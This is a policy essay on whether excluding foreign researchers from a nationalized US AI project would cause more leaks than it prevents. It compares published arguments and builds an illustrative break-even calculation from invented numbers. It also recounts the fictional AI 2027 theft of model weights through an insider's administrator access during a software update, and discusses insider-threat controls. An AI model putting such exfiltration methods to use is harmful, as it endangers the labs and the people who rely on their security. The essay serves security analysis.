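Even a phased takeover would end with most foreign researchers outside the classified work. Whether that protects secrets depends on how much the excluded researchers would take to a rival, and how much spies would have passed on if everyone had stayed. Nobody has measured either quantity, so the debate rests on argument. Most writers on the subject wanted either tighter security or open recruitment, and wrote little about what departing staff might reveal.

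### Arguments for locking down the labs

Aschenbrenner conceded in *Situational Awareness* that strict security would slow research. He argued that the country would still gain by working at 90 percent of full speed with its secrets safe, because it would have no lead if a rival copied everything. One lab has little reason to accept the slowdown if its competitors don't, so he thought it was in the national interest for all of them to accept it. The 10 percent slowdown was his illustration, and a project that lost between a quarter and two thirds of its US research staff would probably slow down by much more.

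Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, reached a similar view after interviewing more than 100 specialists for the consultancy Gladstone AI. They describe Chinese officials pressuring people through their relatives, starting with a family member's healthcare or career and escalating to imprisonment. A former national security official told them that Chinese students in a Berkeley dormitory panicked during a power cut because they would miss a timed check-in. The source is anonymous and the story concerns students, so it is weak evidence about lab staff.

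The report accepts a "direct trade-off between security and technical bench depth" and does not recommend excluding every foreign researcher. It calls for many more Limited Access Authorizations and a faster clearance process that also uses advertising data from phones and searches in foreign languages. An executive order would protect labs from wrongful termination suits when they dismiss people who fail the process. The report acknowledges that the government would have to decide what to do with those people, but redacts the details of the tools available.

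Aschenbrenner did not discuss staff who fail vetting, but his argument that the labs were already exposed gives a strong reason to worry about them. He wrote that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to anyone who knew the key secrets. Friends had told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed almost everyone credited on Google's Gemini paper and offered them senior posts. Such an offer would be more tempting to a researcher who had just lost access to her work.

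Arnold (2025) proposes a narrower lockdown in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. Only staff working on the highest-risk models would need federal clearances, and those models and the methods behind them would be state secrets. For intermediate-risk models, the state would enforce secrecy only around especially sensitive parts, such as the weights and new algorithms. Arnold doesn't mention foreign staff, but many could keep their jobs under his plan. Those working on the most advanced models would still lose access, and a rival would want their knowledge most.

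### Arguments for keeping foreign researchers

Just Security argued that treating every foreign national as a presumed risk would undercut the advantage that vetting is supposed to protect. It named China as the main alternative destination for foreign researchers, citing Qiming, a state program that recruits researchers abroad. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy, Simon (2026) accepted tighter controls in sensitive areas but warned that overly broad restrictions push talent elsewhere and speed up China's effort to build its own capacity. Lohn (2026) testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that American policies that repelled foreign talent had already helped China's recruitment drive.

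These arguments are about losing talent. A researcher who moves to Beijing strengthens Chinese AI even if she never reveals a secret, but a supporter of lockdown could accept that loss to protect new results. Vetting by conduct, the approach favored in Just Security, also can't identify someone whom Chinese officials have not yet approached. The best answer to this objection is that a citizenship rule would admit US citizens of Chinese origin, and Harris and Harris, on the other side of the debate, agree that the pressure reaches those citizens too.

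Aschenbrenner's main historical example of successful secrecy also involved a foreign researcher. In 1940 Leo Szilard helped persuade Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite. German physicists mismeasured graphite and turned to heavy water, which was harder to obtain. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German program, but Fermi had access to the work and kept it secret.

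### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examined whether merging the labs would make theft harder. The research group reasoned that a single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection, but would also give China a stronger reason to attack, perhaps before the defenses were ready. A very large project might be easier to penetrate, because it would have more people and buildings for spies to target. Forethought could not say whether the weights would be safer overall, and tentatively opposed centralization, mainly because it would concentrate power.

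Forethought did not consider clearances or citizenship, but merging the labs would remove the American employers that an excluded researcher could otherwise work for. But separate labs share many methods, so one badly protected lab could give away what the others were guarding. Forethought believed the government could require strong security at several labs, but if that included clearances at all of them, foreign researchers would have no more choice than under a single project.

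### Who loses access in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in April 2025, the Pentagon requires everyone working on models at OpenBrain, an invented company, to get a security clearance. The requirement comes in May 2027 with a two-month deadline, and most staff get their clearances in time. Some non-Americans, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathizers lose their roles or their jobs. The company removes the safety sympathizers because it fears they might become whistleblowers. One spy, who is not a Chinese national, keeps sending algorithmic secrets to Beijing until wiretaps expose him in August.

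The two-month deadline is optimistic, since a Top Secret clearance takes about eight months on average. The scenario also leaves out where the dismissed researchers go, and none of them reveals anything. It was not written to test whether exclusion causes leaks, so the absence of a leak in it is not evidence that exclusion wouldn't cause one.

### How a takeover could cause a leak

None of these authors argues that a takeover would cause the leak it was meant to prevent. Hastings-Woodhouse came close, warning that a careless and insecure project "may do more damage to national security than the status quo", but she did not tie the warning to foreign staff. Just Security predicted that exclusion would push the best researchers toward foreign competitors, without claiming that they would hand over secrets. The full claim has to be pieced together from these parts, and it involves three separate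 routes.

Excluded researchers could take methods abroad. According to Harris and Harris, researchers at the labs generally believe that some insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain them to another in ten minutes. But Harris and Harris also advise assuming that the Chinese government already knows every algorithmic secret the American labs have today. If that assumption is right, an excluded researcher would take little that is new to China, while any agents who stayed would pass on whatever the project discovered next. Chinese labs also find methods themselves. DeepSeek published three fairly simple techniques that, according to Harris and Harris, together improved its computing efficiency more than tenfold.

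Hurried vetting could let in an agent among the people a takeover brings in, such as replacement engineers, guards and contractors. If a lab has never checked its staff, any agents among them are already inside, and even a poor check might remove some. But a clearance may also lead managers to trust existing employees more, which could give an agent whom the lab had kept at a distance access to its most sensitive work.

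Secrets could also escape while the project moves them or changes who can see them. Engineers would copy weights to government data centers, administrators would reassign thousands of permissions, and foreign researchers would write handover notes on methods that nobody had written down. In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence steals a model in February, after the government has ordered tighter security but before it takes effect. The thieves use an insider's administrator access during a routine software update, take about 4 percent of the model from each of some 25 servers, and finish in under two hours. A large transfer of weights would be good cover for a theft like that.

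Advance notice makes this worse, because staff who know they will lose access have time to copy files. Anthropic's foreign employees had only hours in June 2026, which left too little time for a proper handover but also little time for copying. The phased plan would allow a better handover but would also leave the project vulnerable for months. This danger has little to do with nationality, since a citizen could steal weights during a transfer just as easily.

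### What the law can stop a departing researcher from doing

Trade-secret law protects unpublished training methods. A lab can sue a former employee who discloses or uses them, and prosecutors can charge her if she does so deliberately. Economic espionage, the charge that failed against Linwei Ding, carries up to 15 years in prison. The law does not cover her general skill, including her sense of which experiments are worth running. Knowledge of failed experiments can count as a trade secret, but proving that she used it is very hard, because the experiments a rival decided not to run leave no trace.

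California courts would not normally keep an excluded researcher from taking a new job, because the state voids almost all noncompete agreements. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge can forbid particular disclosures but cannot bar someone from a job merely because of what she knows. British law is more permissive of noncompetes, and Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing staff in London to stay out of work for up to a year. Even a valid court order would be hard to enforce against a lab in Hangzhou, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

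Export law can cover conversations, but most AI training methods are not on the control list, so a researcher can usually discuss them abroad without a license unless the recipient or the purpose is restricted. The government could add these methods to the list or restrict the work itself. In October 2022, for example, it barred "US persons", meaning American citizens, green-card holders and anyone in the United States, from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license. A similar rule for AI would stop an American from working for a lab in Shanghai, but it would not apply to a Chinese colleague who had gone home and given up her green card.

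Secrecy law carries the heaviest penalties but fits these researchers poorly. A researcher excluded at the start never signs the lifelong nondisclosure agreement that binds cleared staff, and she learned the methods while they were private. The Espionage Act might still apply, because it protects closely held information relating to the national defense whether or not officials have classified it. Prosecutors would have to convince a court that the training methods in her memory meet that description, a largely untested argument. The government can also impose secrecy on private inventions, but only through patent applications, and a lab that wants to hide a method is unlikely to file one.

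Officials could try to keep an excluded researcher in the country, since immigration rules allow them to stop a non-citizen from leaving if they believe she is likely to disclose defense information. Qian Xuesen was under such restrictions for five years and still went on to join an elite group of scientists in China (Wu 2024). Holding hundreds of AI researchers would frighten off recruits and give those held a reason to help a rival later.

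Paying researchers to stay would be less damaging. Giving 400 of them $1 million each for a year of open work would cost $400 million. Harris and Harris put the infrastructure spending of the largest cloud companies at about $300 billion for 2025, so the payments would equal a little over 0.1 percent of it. Some researchers would still leave, but fewer would need a new employer at once.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

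Suppose the project must either exclude a group of foreign researchers or keep them all. A simple rule can compare the leaks from each choice. Exclusion leaks more when

qK > p(K + FT)

Here q is the share of the group who join a rival because of the exclusion, and p is the share of retained staff who are agents. K is the value of what one person knows now, F is the value of the new secrets each person learns per month, and T is the number of months until investigators detect an agent.

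Suppose, with invented numbers, that exclusion sends an extra 5 percent of a group to rivals (q) and that 1 percent of the group are agents (p). Each person who goes to a rival takes one unit of knowledge (K), and each agent who stays passes on one unit plus another 0.2 a month (F) until detected. In a group of 400, exclusion sends 20 more people to rivals and leaks 20 units. Retention keeps four agents inside, who leak 13.6 units in total if investigators detect them after 12 months and 23.2 units if detection takes 24 months. The two choices leak the same amount when detection takes T = (K/F)(q/p − 1), which is 20 months here.

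| Change from the starting example | q | p | K | F | Retention becomes worse after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% | 1 | 0.2 | 20 months |
| Fewer agents | 5% | 0.2% | 1 | 0.2 | 120 months |
| As many agents as added departures | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0.2 | Immediately |
| More departures to rivals | 15% | 1% | 1 | 0.2 | 70 months |
| Rival already knows three quarters of the secrets | 5% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.2 | 5 months |
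| Five times as many new secrets | 5% | 1% | 1 | 1 | 4 months |

The answer depends heavily on how common agents are. At two per thousand, the rate in the earlier example of flagging innocent staff, exclusion would be worse unless agents went undetected for ten years. That is a long time, but Aldrich Ames spied for nine years. Linwei Ding uploaded files for about a year before he stopped. If the rate is 1 percent, exclusion could be better or worse, depending on which plausible delay in catching agents is assumed.

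The rule somewhat overstates the benefit of exclusion because it assumes that an agent who loses access passes on nothing. He would still know K and could report it. Accounting for this removes K from the right-hand side and moves the break-even point in the starting example from 20 months to 25. If the citizens who take over the work were half as likely to be agents, exclusion would lower the risk by only half a percentage point. Setting p to 0.5 percent in the original rule moves the break-even point to 45 months. However, the case for exclusion is strengthened by the fact that an agent can copy documents, while a researcher who leaves honestly takes only what she remembers.

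The rule also leaves out theft of the weights, which excluded staff can no longer commit. Suppose the weights are worth 50 times what one researcher knows, and each agent has a 5 percent chance of stealing them. Retention then leaks an additional 0.01 × 0.05 × 50, or 2.5 percent. At 12 months, its total rises from 3.4 to 5.9 percent, making it worse than exclusion. If stronger controls cut each agent's chance to 1 percent, the total falls to 3.9 percent and exclusion is worse again.

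The project can achieve that reduction without excluding anyone. It could limit direct access to the full weights, which most lab work does not require, as Sella Nevo pointed out in AI Frontiers. It could also require two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks, as the National Security Agency began doing after Edward Snowden's leaks. With both measures, a lab could keep a foreign researcher on new training methods while making it very difficult for her to take the model.

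### How quickly the knowledge goes stale

The break-even rule treats K as fixed, but a departing researcher's knowledge loses value while she looks for a job, moves and settles in. It loses value faster when the rival is closer behind. A six-month-old method is still new to a lab a year behind, but worthless to one three months behind. An agent who stays can report each discovery while it is fresh. If K halves before a departing researcher can use it, exclusion leaks only 2.5 percent in the starting example, and retention becomes the worse option after seven and a half months.

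A good researcher's judgment stays useful longer than her knowledge of any particular method. She can still choose experiments, train colleagues and recognize dead ends after what she knows about her old lab is out of date. These skills aren't secrets, and no law keeps her from using them. If they are what a rival gains, exclusion causes a loss of talent more than a leak, as Just Security and Simon argue.

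Greater automation would make losing staff less harmful in some ways. Harris and Harris reported that by February 2025 AI was already writing up to half of the code at one or more frontier labs, though writing code is only part of research. In *AI 2027*, sidelining staff is "only somewhat costly" because AI already does so much of the work. A month later in the scenario, removing every human would still slow the company's research by 50 percent. Losing 40 percent of its researchers would slow research by about 20 percent if they all contributed equally. But some would contribute more than others, and the scenario suggests that the most valuable would be those with the best judgment about what to try next, so losing a few of them could matter more than losing a hundred programmers.

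Secrets would also become outdated sooner. By June 2027 the fictional company makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month, so what a dismissed researcher knows would be badly out of date within weeks. A faster pace also makes retention riskier because it raises F, the new secrets an agent can collect each month. The scenario's forecast is now about a year and a half later, and no one has shown that research can speed up that much.

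Automation could also make each insider more dangerous. A researcher at a lab today mostly knows the work of her own team. If a model has helped with everyone's research and can explain it, a spy could ask it about methods far outside his own job. The project could block or log such questions. It would also need fewer people with full access, which would make careful vetting easier.

Someone who leaves with only the outline of a method may not remember the settings that make it work. Today the new employer would need skilled engineers and months of experiments to find them. But a rival could also automate its research. With enough computing power and AI systems that can do research well, it could test thousands of variations, so even a vague recollection might be worth much more to it.
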